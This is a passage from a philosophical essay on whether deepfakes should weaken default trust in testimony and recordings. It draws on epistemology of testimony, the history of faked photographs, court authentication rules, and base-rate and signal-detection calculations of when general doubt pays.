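A reader is entitled to trust by default only until she has reason to think that conditions are abnormal. Learning that the internet is full of convincing fakes may well give her such a reason.

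### Whether the number of fakes is a reason to doubt this one

*Misinformation and higher-order evidence* (Ball, Koliousis and colleagues, 2024) describes a town with a new restaurant. Residents share reports of their meals, and an oracle reveals that only a certain fraction of the residents report reliably, without saying which ones. Philosophers call the oracle's news higher-order evidence because it is about how good one's other evidence is, rather than about the food. News that many online videos are fake is the same kind of evidence.

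Those who think such news is a defeater point out that a good fake would have looked exactly the same to the viewer. She has no evidence against that possibility, and if the fake-barn argument is sound, she may lack knowledge even when the clip is genuine. Matthews and Kidd add a case involving a different kind of luck, in which a radiologist sees a tumor that a hacker has added to the scan of a patient who happens to have cancer. A viewer who believed a deepfake of a minister taking bribes would likewise be right by accident if the minister really had taken them.

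Their opponents reply that every source can go wrong. People mistake a bush for a dog at dusk and remember details that never happened, and textbooks contain errors. If the mere possibility of error made a belief unjustified, no belief would be justified, including the belief that fakes are common. Ball and colleagues connect this position with Reid, Coady and Burge. A resident of the restaurant town has no specific reason to doubt the neighbor in front of her, so perhaps she should believe the neighbor's report and ignore the oracle.

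The reply answers the worry that fakes are possible, but not the worry that they are common. Suppose a nurse learns that 60 of her ward's 100 thermometers are broken and that nobody knows which. Nothing about the one in her hand suggests it is broken, but she would be unwise to trust its reading. If only one of the 100 were broken, she could go on using them much as before. Her information is equally general in both cases, so the difference must come from the proportion of broken thermometers.

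Ball and colleagues also used computer simulations to compare full trust with a strategy in which the hearer matches her confidence in each report to the known share of reliable ones. If 97% are reliable, she will hardly notice the adjustment. If 40% are, she should not believe a report without further evidence. The prevalence of unreliable reports can therefore weaken a belief slightly or greatly, and whether it defeats the belief seems to depend mainly on two things.

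How far to trust a clip depends partly on how often that kind of source publishes fakes. The share of fakes across the whole internet is a poor guide to a clip from a broadcaster that employs people to check footage. A reader who hears that half of widely viewed online content is fake has good reason to doubt a clip of a bribe if she knows nothing that sets the account that posted it apart from others. The same news gives her a reason to doubt the broadcaster too, but she can largely set that doubt aside because she knows how the broadcaster checks its footage.

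Viewers can also consider whether somebody would have exposed a fake by now. In a hypothetical set of 100 clips of a flood in a city center, 20 are fake. Thousands of residents can see whether the streets are under water, so within two days they expose 18 of the fakes and wrongly accuse none of the genuine clips. Only 2 of the remaining 82 clips, or about 2%, are fake. In a second set of 100 clips, showing private meetings, 20 are also fake, but outsiders expose only 2 of them. Of the remaining 98 clips, 18 are fake, or about 18%. A viewer who can't tell real from fake by looking therefore still has good reason to believe the flood clips that remain unchallenged after two days.

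On this account, anti-reductionists are right that a reader doesn't need to rule out fakery before believing each thing she sees, but evidence that isn't specific to a clip can still be a reason to doubt it. Burge could accept this, since his principle allows any stronger reason to outweigh the presumption of truth.

### Whether "trust nothing" undermines itself

Most people learned from others that fakes are common, by reading an interview with a forensics expert, a summary of an experiment or a warning from the head of Instagram. The advice to trust nothing reaches them in the same way. A reader who took this advice literally would have to doubt both the advice and the evidence for it.

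Universal disbelief is self-defeating. Someone who disbelieves every report has to conclude that the reports of widespread fakery are false, and so loses her reason for disbelieving anything. She also contradicts herself if one expert says that most videos online are fake and another denies it, because she has to hold that both are wrong when one of them must be right.

The ancient skeptic Sextus Empiricus compared skeptical arguments to a laxative that leaves the body along with what it was meant to flush out. A modern reader could likewise take the warning about fakes seriously, stop believing what she reads, and then stop believing the warning. She can suspend judgment on everything without contradicting herself, but she can no longer call this a rational response to the number of fakes, because she now has no view on how many there are.

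The policy of waiting for confirmation fares best. The reader can compare several independent studies of fake videos, and she can make a fake video herself in a few minutes, which is direct evidence that convincing fakes are possible. But to learn how common they are, she has to rely on researchers who have counted them, so the policy works only if she lets some testimony confirm other testimony.

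A skeptic might answer that the advice covers only images and recordings, while the evidence about fakes comes in writing. That would remove the inconsistency, but the skepticism would no longer be blanket. It would also be strange to distrust only images and recordings when AI can write an article at least as easily as it can make a video.

A person can believe experts who report that fakes are common in some places and still trust other testimony, such as railway timetables. The skeptic may answer that she is assuming testimony is reliable only for the sake of argument: if it is reliable, we should believe the experts who say it is full of fakes, and so it isn't reliable after all. This would be a good argument if the experts had said that most testimony of every kind was false, but they haven't.

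### Clips and voices with no speaker

Reid, Coady and Burge all defend trust in what people say, but if an account posts the bribery clip without a caption, it isn't clear that anyone has said anything. The context may supply the statement, since a news agency that puts footage without a caption in its main feed is presenting it as a record of events, while a comedy account that does the same is not.

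Some philosophers think a speaker's act of telling is what justifies the hearer's belief. On this "assurance view," someone who tells a friend that the ice cream shop is open invites her to rely on him and gives her a kind of guarantee. An unexplained clip carries no such guarantee. Lackey objects that an eavesdropper who overhears the remark receives no guarantee either, yet seems just as well placed to believe it. If Lackey is right, the lack of a speaker need not matter, provided the clip is a reliable sign of what happened.

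It used to be easier to say whether a video was a natural sign of what it showed. Reid thought that people understand facial expressions, gestures and tones of voice by nature, much as they interpret what their senses present to them. He also contrasted human speech, in which people sometimes lie, with what he called the language of nature, which is never false and misleads us only when we misread it. Camera recordings seemed to belong to the language of nature, because light from real objects produced the image. A video generator can now show a minister with a furtive glance and an envelope when the minister was actually at home.

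The tendency to tell the truth that Reid attributes to people can't justify trust in uncaptioned footage, because there may be nobody making a claim. The better justification was always that fake video was expensive to make and therefore rare. So default trust in uncaptioned clips depends on base rates more directly than default trust in speakers does.

Synthetic voices raise a further difficulty. In *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, Graham (2018) separates two entitlements in Burge's theory. A hearer may presume that someone really has asserted what she seems to understand, and then that the assertion is true. If she hears a voice that no person is using to say anything, the first presumption is false, and she is mistaken even though no one has lied to her.

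People use many synthetic voices to make statements of their own. When a computer-generated voice at a station announces a platform change, the railway is responsible for the message, and passengers are right to believe it. When a criminal clones a daughter's voice to ask her mother for money, the criminal is making a false statement while posing as the daughter. Burge can treat this as an ordinary lie, which the mother is entitled to believe until something reveals the deception.

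The hardest case is a program that composes and speaks its own sentences without anyone reviewing them. Burge's argument doesn't require a human speaker, and Graham notes that it would cover a Martian, but it does require a source with beliefs and reasons. Whether a language program has them is disputed. Even if it inherits some connection with truth from the people who wrote its training material, that connection is too loose to support much trust in a particular sentence, because the same program can produce true and false accounts of a minister's finances with equal fluency. A listener who knows she is hearing a program should consider how often it has been right on similar subjects. If she mistakes it for a person, she may, on Burge's view, remain entitled to believe it until she finds out.

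### Lackey's middle view

Lackey thinks that reductionists ask too much of the hearer and anti-reductionists too little. In her best-known example against the anti-reductionists, a group of aliens drops a notebook in front of a passerby. The passerby reads, in what seems to be English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. She has no evidence against the report, but she also has no idea whether these aliens are honest, whether they write fiction or whether their words mean what they do in English. Lackey concludes that it would be irrational to believe them.

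She proposes that both the hearer and the speaker must contribute. The hearer needs some reasons that don't come from testimony, but these only have to make it not irrational to rely on the speaker, which is a much weaker standard than a reductionist would set. The speaker must be a reliable reporter, whether or not the hearer can prove it. Critics reply that at least some mixed views of this kind have the problems of both the views they combine. A very small child, for instance, may not have even weak reasons for trusting her mother.

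A person can report something reliably without believing it. Lackey describes Stella, a teacher who rejects evolution for religious reasons but teaches it accurately from a textbook. Her pupils can learn from her that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, even though she doesn't believe it. By the same reasoning, an anonymous account that automatically reposts traffic camera pictures could be a good source on traffic, even if its owner never looks at the pictures.

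Trust in most anonymous clips is harder to justify on this view. A viewer who sees hens on a trampoline knows that people keep hens and like to film them, and perhaps that is enough reason to believe the clip, provided the account posts genuine footage. With the bribery clip, she knows that an unknown person has posted a damaging video that would be easy to fake. Her general knowledge gives her little reason to rely on it, so she should not believe it yet, even if the poster is honest.

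Suppose she did have a modest reason to trust the account, such as a few accurate posts about the ministry. Whether her belief was justified would still depend on where the clip came from, which she couldn't tell from anything on her screen. The belief could be justified if a clerk in the minister's office had filmed the meeting, but not if a rival's campaign worker had generated the clip after copying a few true stories to build up the account.

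An honest clerk who has to stay anonymous may have filmed exactly what happened and still have given strangers too little reason to believe her. Her best option is probably to take the original file to a reporter who can confirm who she is, check her story and publish it under a name readers already know.

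## The case for trusting by source and social practice

If the reporter publishes the clerk's clip, readers have more reason to believe it than when it came from an unknown account, though the footage is identical, because a named person has now checked where it came from and stands to lose by being wrong. This difference is the basis of a third position in the debate, whose defenders hold that recordings have always owed much of their authority to the people and institutions that made, kept and vouched for them. On this view, convincing fakes are a reason to care more about where footage comes from, but not to doubt all footage equally.

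### A guarantee outside the video

Keith Raymond Harris applies this idea to skepticism in his 2024 essay for Psyche. The man in Stroud's room of televisions can check whether the screens agree, but he learns little about the world outside by doing so. Online viewers have a similar problem, because a faker could generate several matching videos of an invented event.

Harris borrows his answer from René Descartes, who worried in the 17th century that a demon might be feeding him false experiences. Descartes replied that a perfect God would not allow such thorough deception. Most philosophers think Descartes's argument is circular, but Harris keeps its structure. Nothing inside a video guarantees that it is accurate, so the guarantee has to come from outside, and it can come from a source known to be honest and competent.

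This argument answers a skeptic who says nobody can know which videos are genuine because nobody can spot fakes by looking. Someone who also distrusts every source can reject it, but they would then have to doubt far more than video, including written reports and other testimony.

Harris also denies that viewers could ever safely ignore the source. Long before deepfakes, people misled viewers by changing a clip's speed, using lookalikes or lying about where it was filmed.

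### Habgood-Coote on relying on a practice

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, gives the fullest defense of this position. He argues against the popular story that deepfakes will wreck shared knowledge, have no precedent and need a technological solution. His argument against the first claim has five steps.

1. Rini assumes that viewers once relied on nobody when they watched a video, and that deepfakes make them rely on whoever made it.
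2. This overlooks a third possibility, which is relying on a whole group of people who follow shared rules.
3. We already rely on instruments in this way. Someone who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed, made and maintained it, though she couldn't name any of them.
4. A camera is an instrument too, so the value of a recording depends on how well people keep to the rules for filming, editing and publishing.
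5. Passing off a deepfake as real breaks those rules, but so do misleading cuts and false captions. Deepfakes therefore make video somewhat less reliable without changing what kind of evidence it is.

The third step comes from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who calls this kind of reliance "diffuse." His other example is a person who reasons that if a dramatic event had happened, she would have heard about it by now. She is relying on people's general habit of passing on news rather than on anyone in particular. Dominic Lopes, a philosopher of photography, makes a similar point about news pictures. Editing software made them easy to alter decades ago, and in his view people kept trusting them because the profession punishes those who alter them.

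The argument is weakest at the word "somewhat" in the fifth step. Habgood-Coote accepts that if enough people broke the rules, the practice would no longer justify belief, and a critic could say that deepfakes have brought us to that point. He replies that photographers faked so much in the past that the critic would have to doubt recordings in general, including those from before AI.

### How newspapers came to reject faked photographs

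Faking photographs is nearly as old as photography. Early photographic plates couldn't capture a landscape and a bright sky in one exposure, so many 19th-century photographers combined two negatives, and some used the same sky in several pictures. Portrait studios employed artists to make clients look better in their portraits.

Others meant to deceive. In the 1860s, William Mumler sold portraits in which the ghosts of his sitters' relatives seemed to appear behind them. He made them by exposing the same plate more than once, and experienced photographers who watched him work couldn't detect the trick. After his trial in 1869, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1871, the Paris photographer Eugène Appert produced scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that had just fallen. He photographed actors, replaced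 their heads with those of real Communards and added dates and names. In the 1930s, a historian still believed that these were unaltered photographs of staged events.

News pictures were little better. A writer in 1884 said that newspapers altered every photograph to some degree before printing it, and filmmakers used toy boats to show naval battles of the Spanish-American War of 1898. Habgood-Coote draws on the historian Andie Tucher to explain what changed. In the 1880s, reporters used "fake" as a neutral word for adding colorful details to a story. By the late 1890s, they had begun to define themselves as people who stick to facts, and the word had become an insult. News photographers then began to define themselves the same way. Some papers kept altering pictures, including the *New York Evening Graphic*, which printed staged composites of scandals in the 1920s, but altered news photographs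 became less common after the 1930s.

This history shows that a profession can make its pictures more trustworthy without any new way of detecting fakes. It is weaker evidence that trust was reasonable all along. A careful reader in 1890 should have doubted the details of most newspaper pictures, and readers two generations later could trust them more because photographers had changed how they worked. That change took decades and depended on editors knowing who their photographers were.

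### Why the same tape can settle one scandal and not another

Sorell argues in *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections* that the political effect of a recording, real or fake, depends on the media around it. The Watergate tape ended Nixon's presidency at a time when newspapers and broadcasters mostly agreed on the facts and a largely trusting public was following the story closely. In contrast, senior politicians and millions of Donald Trump's supporters denied or explained away the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, even though people around the world had watched it live on television.

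A divided audience is also an obstacle for fakers. To swing an election, they have to know which voters are undecided and what worries them, choose the right moment and get the fake onto sites those voters use. If many activists release fakes of the same candidate at once, they may expose the disinformation campaign. Sorell concludes that deepfakes are unlikely to make things much worse in a system already full of misinformation that people willingly accept.

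Even if he is right, this is not very reassuring, because his claim is about how much harm deepfakes add, not how accurate people's beliefs are. It also exposes a danger in trusting by source. If each party's supporters trust only friendly outlets, each group will believe different footage and dismiss the rest as fake. A source deserves trust for its record of accuracy, and a reader's loyalty to it is not evidence of that record.

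Sorell also argues that picture quality matters less than people assume. The actress Ambra Battilana Gutierrez secretly recorded the film producer Harvey Weinstein seeming to admit that he had groped her. The poor sound made the recording more believable, since people expect poor sound from a hidden microphone. A faker can now imitate that too, but can't easily imitate Gutierrez herself, who could explain when and how she made the recording.

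Viewers also draw on what they know about the person shown. RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023) describes an older experiment in which a leading detection program gave a convincing deepfake of Vladimir Putin an 8% chance of being artificial, while viewers put the chance at 70%. One reason was that the viewers could ask whether Putin would talk like that. This question can mislead them when someone does act out of character, and it helps little with the bribery clip, because some ministers do take bribes.

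In response to worries like Rini's, Wilde (2025) also points to institutions, arguing in *Pyrite or Panic?*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that better backstops are available but are not digital. Such a backstop might work as Habgood-Coote suggests, with sources checking one another and none serving as the final authority. In the bribery case, the minister's bank and the contractor could check the clerk's clip.

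### How a recording becomes evidence in court

Courts have long had to decide whom to believe about a recording. In US federal courts, whoever offers a recording must first authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they say it is. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, George Washington Law Review, 2026) describes two main ways of doing this.

In the first method, a witness who saw the event says that the recording shows it fairly and accurately. Judges settled on this method in the 19th century by treating photographs, like paintings, as illustrations of a witness's testimony. Strictly speaking, the testimony is the evidence, and the picture only helps to explain it.

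Under the second, the "silent witness" theory, someone who knows the recording system explains why its results are reliable, and nobody needs to have seen the event. In a 1976 appeal over a bank robbery, the camera had started only after the staff were locked in the vault, so none of them could say whether the film was accurate. The court accepted the prints because other witnesses explained how the camera worked, who had removed and kept the film, and how it was developed.

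The clerk could authenticate the bribery clip by the first method, and if a security camera had caught the meeting, the building's security manager could use the second. An anonymous upload with nobody to explain it would be much harder to authenticate. But the standard isn't high, and federal courts rarely exclude photographs. Once a judge admits a recording, jurors still decide how much weight to give it.

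### Fakes that no detector can catch

Diamantis and colleagues ask what would happen if detection failed completely. They imagine "deepest fakes," which cost nothing to make and that nobody can tell from genuine recordings by examining the content. They expect such fakes to arrive because developers can use each new detector to train a better generator. Cameras that certify their own files wouldn't solve the problem either, since someone could use one to film a fake playing on a screen.

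They concede to the skeptic that it would be rational to distrust nearly all digital media if such fakes were plentiful and viewers had no reason to trust whoever supplied a video. But jurors have information beyond the video itself.

Their example is a lawsuit over a car crash. A woman filming her dog caught the crash in the background, and her video shows that the plaintiff's light was green. She doesn't know either driver. She testifies that she made the video with her phone's ordinary settings, and she brings the phone, which still holds the same file. Software could have produced an identical video, but it is hard to see why she would fake one and commit perjury for strangers. The jury can reasonably believe the video without a forensic test.

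Courts have had to treat spoken evidence the same way for centuries. In experiments, people tell truth from lies only about 54% of the time. English and American courts once barred witnesses who seemed likely to lie, including criminal defendants, the parties to civil cases and their spouses. From the 1840s, legislators abolished these rules one after another, and courts came to rely on cross-examination and on comparing testimony with other evidence. Diamantis and colleagues point out that banning every recording that someone could have faked would be harsher than the old rules, which never barred all witnesses.

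They therefore see little need for new rules on deepfakes. In 2024, the US committee responsible for the evidence rules answered "not yet" to several proposed changes, according to e-Discovery Team's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence*. Several courts have already rejected challenges that rested only on the possibility that a recording was fake.

The dog video is an easy case because the witness has nothing to gain. In a British custody dispute, a mother submitted faked audio that made her former husband sound dangerous. She had an obvious motive, and finding the file on her phone would have proved little. If nobody can detect the fakery and no other evidence supports the recording, a jury should give it little more weight than her unsupported word. This will sometimes be unfair to a parent with a genuine recording.

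The article also finds gaps in the arguments of Habgood-Coote and Harris. Rules against faking are hard to enforce if nobody can identify the fakes, and most people in a lawsuit are not professional photographers with a reputation to protect. Harris's advice to rely on trusted sources helps a news channel's audience, but the channel still has to decide whether to believe footage sent in by a stranger. Both objections are fair, but the courtroom method partly answers them, because a newsroom can question the stranger too.

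An ordinary reader doesn't have a court's means of checking a recording. A court can spend weeks on one, order people to produce documents and threaten liars with prison, though prosecutions for perjury are rare. Diamantis and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about the public. They argue that people have always been able to type lies, and that readers learned not to believe everything they read online without giving up on text altogether. The comparison is a good one, but they don't measure how well people learned this. Sorell reports that in early 2022, a majority of Republicans were still thought to believe that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election.

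### When institutions are distrusted, captured or absent

Trusting by source can guide what people should believe, but it can't make them believe it. Tech Policy Press' *In Post Authenticity AI Age Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* argues that a certificate of authenticity means nothing to citizens who distrust whoever issued it, and that the institutions people would need to trust are losing their standing. Harris accepts that people sometimes withhold trust from a source that deserves it or give it to one that doesn't. Widely trusted broadcasters showed the Moon landing to the public, and some viewers still decided that the director Stanley Kubrick had helped to fake it.

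Justified distrust is a more serious problem. Stalin had his enemies airbrushed out of official photographs. Habgood-Coote himself warns against simply defending established news organizations, because institutions have often spread ignorance, as in the propaganda of empires. Photographs can also misrepresent people when nobody is trying to mislead. Until the 1980s, manufacturers adjusted color film to suit white skin, so it portrayed people with darker skin inaccurately.

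The best reply is that readers should judge institutions by their records on particular subjects. A state broadcaster may be reliable on football results but useless on corruption. Independent courts and rival newspapers can expose one another's failures. This reply is much weaker where one government controls all the courts and newspapers, and people there may do better to rely on individuals they know.

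Many important clips come from bystanders with no institution behind them. The woman with the dog had none, but she had a name and a phone and was willing to answer questions. Informal groups can also check sources. In 2014, Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to expose Twitter accounts posing as Black people. But such checks take time and do little for witnesses like the clerk if they know no reporters, so anyone who trusts by source will miss some true reports.

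The last objection is that today's habits of trust formed when convincing fakes were slow and expensive to make. Habgood-Coote answered in 2023 that realistic deepfakes still took a lot of skill. That is no longer true. *Deepfakes in Court* (2025) notes that anyone with an internet connection and basic skills can now make them. Habgood-Coote also suggested shutting down forums and removing free deepfake tools, which would achieve less now that the tools are common.

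When fakes are easy to make, a source's good track record can become misleading. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 clips a year from strangers. 80% of the genuine clips and 4% of the fakes pass its checks, and it publishes every clip that passes.

| Fakes among 1,000 clips received | Genuine clips published | Fakes published | Share of published clips that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 784 | about 1 | 0.1% |
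| 500 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 900 | 80 | 36 | 31% |

The newsroom is equally careful in every row. In the first, its record is nearly perfect, mainly because strangers send it so few fakes. A reader who trusted it for that record would be badly misled if fakes became as common as in the last row. It therefore helps to know how a source checks its material as well as how often it has been right. The newsroom could respond by publishing only clips from people it has identified and questioned, though it would lose some genuine ones.

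### What reductionists and anti-reductionists can both accept

A source's record of accuracy is the kind of positive reason a reductionist asks for, and Fricker would let readers learn about it partly from other people. An anti-reductionist has a defeater when an unknown account posts a scandalous clip in a stream full of fakes. Both can therefore believe the reporter who has questioned the clerk and withhold judgment on the anonymous version.

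Reductionists and anti-reductionists still disagree about an unfamiliar source when nothing seems wrong. If a new account posts a video of a village fair, the anti-reductionist can simply believe it, while the reductionist needs a reason to, though ordinary circumstances will usually supply one.

Reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree more about people who have never thought about their sources. Suppose two neighbors believe the same accurate newspaper report about the minister. One has compared the paper's stories with court findings for years, while the other reads it because her parents did. An anti-reductionist can say that both beliefs are justified, as long as the second neighbor would notice signs that the report was unreliable. A reductionist will probably say that only the first neighbor's belief is justified.

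Now suppose the paper has secretly fired the staff who check its footage. On Goldberg's account of instruments, a belief is unjustified if the people behind the instrument have stopped following the proper rules, even if the belief is true. If this also applies to recordings, neither neighbor is justified in believing the paper's next video, and neither can know that what it shows is true. A reductionist who cares only about the reasons a reader has might say that the first neighbor's belief is justified until she hears about the firings.

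## How common fakes must be before general doubt pays

A reader who knows nothing about the account that posted a clip, and can't judge the clip by looking, has little to go on except how often clips of that kind are false. If enough of them are false, even someone who normally trusts by default should doubt the clip. The threshold depends on how well the reader can tell true items from false ones, and on how much worse it is to believe something false than to miss something true.

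### A warning about 1,000 items

If 900 of 1,000 news items are true, and readers accept 60% of the true items and 30% of the false ones, they end up with 540 true beliefs and 30 false ones. *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) takes these acceptance rates from psychology experiments.

Someone then warns them to be more skeptical, and both acceptance rates fall by 10 percentage points. They now accept 450 true items and 20 false ones, which is 90 fewer true items and 10 fewer false ones than before. The warning therefore helps only if believing a false item is more than 9 times as bad as missing a true one.

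If half the items are false, the same warning prevents 50 true beliefs and 50 false ones. It then does more good than harm if a false belief is even slightly worse than a missed truth.

| False items in 1,000 | True beliefs lost | False beliefs prevented | How many times worse a false belief must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 1 | more than 99 |
| 50 | 95 | 5 | more than 19 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | more than 9 |
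| 250 | 75 | 25 | more than 3 |
| 500 | 50 | 50 | more than 1 |
| 900 | 10 | 90 | more than 0.11 |

These thresholds hold only if the warning lowers acceptance of true and false items equally. If it lowered acceptance of false items by 10 points and of true items by only 2, 18 true beliefs would be lost in the first example, and the threshold would fall from 9 to 1.8. Experiments are needed to determine whether real warnings are that selective.

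The starting rates of 60% and 30% are rough, but they don't affect the thresholds. Acerbi and colleagues explain in an appendix, *Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information* (2022), that researchers hand-picked most of the stories in these experiments and some stories were quite old. One team avoided both problems by testing popular stories within 72 hours of publication. Its participants accepted 57% of true news and 37% of false news.

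The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A reader could apply his ratio to videos that accuse people of crimes, such as ministers taking bribes, and treat believing a false video as ten times as bad as doubting a real one. General doubt would then be better than general belief if more than one such video in 11 was false.

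The table also understates the harm when people respond to a warning by disbelieving things, because it counts a true claim they reject only as a truth they missed, not also as a false belief they acquired.

### Where to set the bar for belief

Signal detection theory gives a more general answer, because it separates how well people tell true from false (discernment) from how readily they accept anything (response bias). Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, count acceptance of a true item as a hit and acceptance of a false one as a false alarm. The two measures are then:

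d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.3) is about −0.52. For readers who accept 60% of true items and 30% of false ones, d' is about 0.78 and c is about 0.14. A positive c means that readers lean toward rejecting items, which is common in experiments. In 203 of the 303 results that Pfänder and Altay collected, people made more errors on true news than on false news.

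The warning in the example raises c from 0.14 to 0.42. It also raises d' slightly, to 0.84, because a fall from 30% to 20% is a larger step on the normal curve than a fall from 60% to 50%. If the warning had made people more cautious without improving their discernment, belief in false items would have fallen only to about 22% when belief in true items fell to 50%. People would then have lost 90 true beliefs and about 8 false ones, and the threshold would be 11 instead of 9.

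To find the best value of c, we need a model of how people judge items. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes the standard one as it applies to visual perception. Each item gives the observer an impression of a certain strength, and the observer says yes to everything above a chosen level. For news, the strength of the impression is how credible the item seems. Impressions of true and false items each follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are d' apart. If zero is halfway between those averages, c is the level above which the reader accepts an item. We can derive the best level in four steps.

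1. An impression of strength x is e^(d'x) times as common among true items as among false ones.
2. If a share p of all items is true, the odds that an item with this impression is true are e^(d'x) × p/(1−p).
3. If a false belief is k times as bad as a missed truth, the reader should accept the item when those odds are greater than k.
4. Setting the odds equal to k and solving for x gives the best criterion, c* = ln[k(1−p)/p]/d'.

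The next table applies the formula to readers with a d' of 0.78.

| Share of items true (p) | Relative cost of a false belief (k) | Best criterion (c*) | True items to accept | False items accepted as a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | −2.83 | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 0 | 65% | 35% |
| 75% | 1 | −1.41 | 96% | 85% |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 65% | 35% |
| 50% | 5 | 2.07 | 5% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 1 | 2.83 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

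In the first row, the best policy is to believe almost everything, which leads to about 100 mistakes in 1,000 items, nearly all of them false beliefs. The readers in the original example make 390 mistakes, because they reject 360 true items and accept 30 false ones. In a stream that is 90% true, their criterion of 0.14 would be ideal only if accepting a false item were about 10 times as bad as rejecting a true one.

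The same criterion is close to ideal if half the items are false and both mistakes are equally bad. Many experiments use an equal mix of true and false items, so participants who seem too skeptical for everyday life may be responding sensibly to the test. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* proposes that people's habit of believing may likewise be a reasonable adaptation to surroundings where most information is accurate. According to *Social Correction on Social Media* (2025), people also typically set a stricter standard when a mistake would have severe consequences.

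The formula also provides the best argument for blanket doubt. Because d' is in the denominator, people who can barely tell true from false should accept almost everything or reject almost everything, and a fairly small change in how common fakes are can switch them from one to the other. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, participants who had received no tips had a median d' of only 0.25 when they judged real headlines and misinformation with AI-made visuals. With that d' and both mistakes equally bad, a reader should accept about 96% of true items and 93% of false ones if 40% of the stream is false, but only about 7% of true items and 4% of false ones if 60% is false.

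Someone who can't tell true items from false ones does best to believe everything until the share of false items passes 1/(1+k), and then to believe nothing, where k is how many times worse it is to believe a false item than to reject a true one. That threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad and 10% if believing a false item is 9 times as bad. Better fakes therefore make the share of false items matter more, favoring doubt only where fakes are common enough and trust where they are rare.

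### What suspending judgment costs

So far readers have either accepted or rejected each item, but a cautious person might instead give it a credence, which is a degree of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). One way to score credences is the Brier rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. The penalty for each item is the square of the difference between the credence and the truth, with a true item counting as 1 and a false one as 0.

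A credence of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 whether the item is true or false. If 90% of items are true, a reader with a credence of 0.9 in each has a squared error of 0.01 on every true item and 0.81 on every false one, for an average of 0.09.

| Credence in every item | Average penalty if 90% are true | Average penalty if 50% are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (believe everything) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
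| 0.5 (suspend judgment) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 (disbelieve everything) | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Among policies that treat every item the same way, suspending judgment is best only when exactly half the items are true. When 90% are true, believing everything works much better than suspending judgment.

Readers can do a little better than giving every item the same credence by using their own impressions. In the 1,000-item example, 540 of the 570 items they accept are true (95%), but so are 360 of the 430 they reject (84%). Setting their credences to those two figures would cut their average penalty from 0.09 to 0.087. If half the items were false, only 36% of the rejected ones would be true, and adjusting in the same way would cut the penalty from 0.25 to 0.227.

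A skeptic may object that suspending judgment means having no credence, rather than a credence of 0.5. The Brier rule can't score someone who refuses to give a number. But a person who sees a video of floodwater two streets away has to stay or leave, and either way they act as if the video has some chance of being genuine.

### A simulation of news readers

Acerbi and colleagues built a computer model to compare fighting false news with encouraging people to believe true news. In the model, 1,000 simulated people come across news over 1,000 time steps. As in real life, a few see a lot of news and most see little. At the starting settings, 5% of the news is misinformation, and people accept about 60% of the reliable news and 30% of the misinformation. The model's score is the number of reliable items people accept minus the number of items of misinformation they accept, as a percentage of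 all items.

They found that cutting acceptance of misinformation from 30% to zero improved the score about as much as raising acceptance of reliable news from 60% to 61%. Even when people began by accepting 90% of misinformation, cutting that to zero improved the score only as much as a 4-point rise in acceptance of reliable news. When misinformation made up 10% of all news, a 3-point rise in acceptance of reliable news improved the score more than eliminating belief in misinformation.

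These results slightly understate the value of removing false beliefs. With the starting settings, reducing acceptance of misinformation to exactly zero should raise the score by 5% of 30 points, or 1.5, while each extra point of acceptance for reliable news should raise it by 0.95. Acceptance of reliable news would therefore have to rise by about 1.6 points, not 1, to have the same effect. The results probably differ because the model draws each person's acceptance rate from a normal curve cut off at zero. Even if the curve is centered on zero, people in the model still accept about 8% of misinformation on average.

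The correction doesn't justify general doubt. If 5% of news were misinformation, a campaign that stopped people believing any of it would still do more harm than good if it also cut their acceptance of reliable news by 2 points. But the result depends heavily on how common misinformation is. If it made up 25% of the news, eliminating belief in it would help as much as a 10-point rise in acceptance of reliable news.

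The model treats a false belief and a missed truth as equally bad. Acerbi and colleagues defend this by arguing that a reliable report could counter every misleading one, so the benefit of believing the first equals the harm of believing the second. They add that much misinformation seems to have had little effect on what people do. The first argument works well for a false claim about a vaccine, because accurate information is easy to find. It works less well for the bribery clip, because if the minister spent that afternoon at home, nobody is likely to have published a report of it. True news is also repetitive, so a reader who rejects one accurate report of an election result will soon see ten others. Both points suggest that a false belief is often worse than a missed truth, though perhaps not 19 times worse, as it would have to be to justify general doubt when 5% of items are fake.

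Misinformation might also become more common when people accept it. Acerbi and colleagues tested this in a further appendix, *Second extension of the model* (2022). The share of misinformation fell by 0.01 percentage points each time someone accepted a reliable item and rose each time someone accepted a misleading one. Misinformation took over in most runs only when each rise was 100 times as large as each fall. At 10 times, reliable news took over completely. This makes sense because people accept about 38 reliable items for every misleading one at the starting settings.

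They considered a hundredfold difference unrealistic. But in their model, the supply of misinformation grows only when people accept it. A person with a video generator can post thousands of fakes that nobody believes, and the share of fakes in circulation will still rise.

### What happens when people discount reports by a known rate

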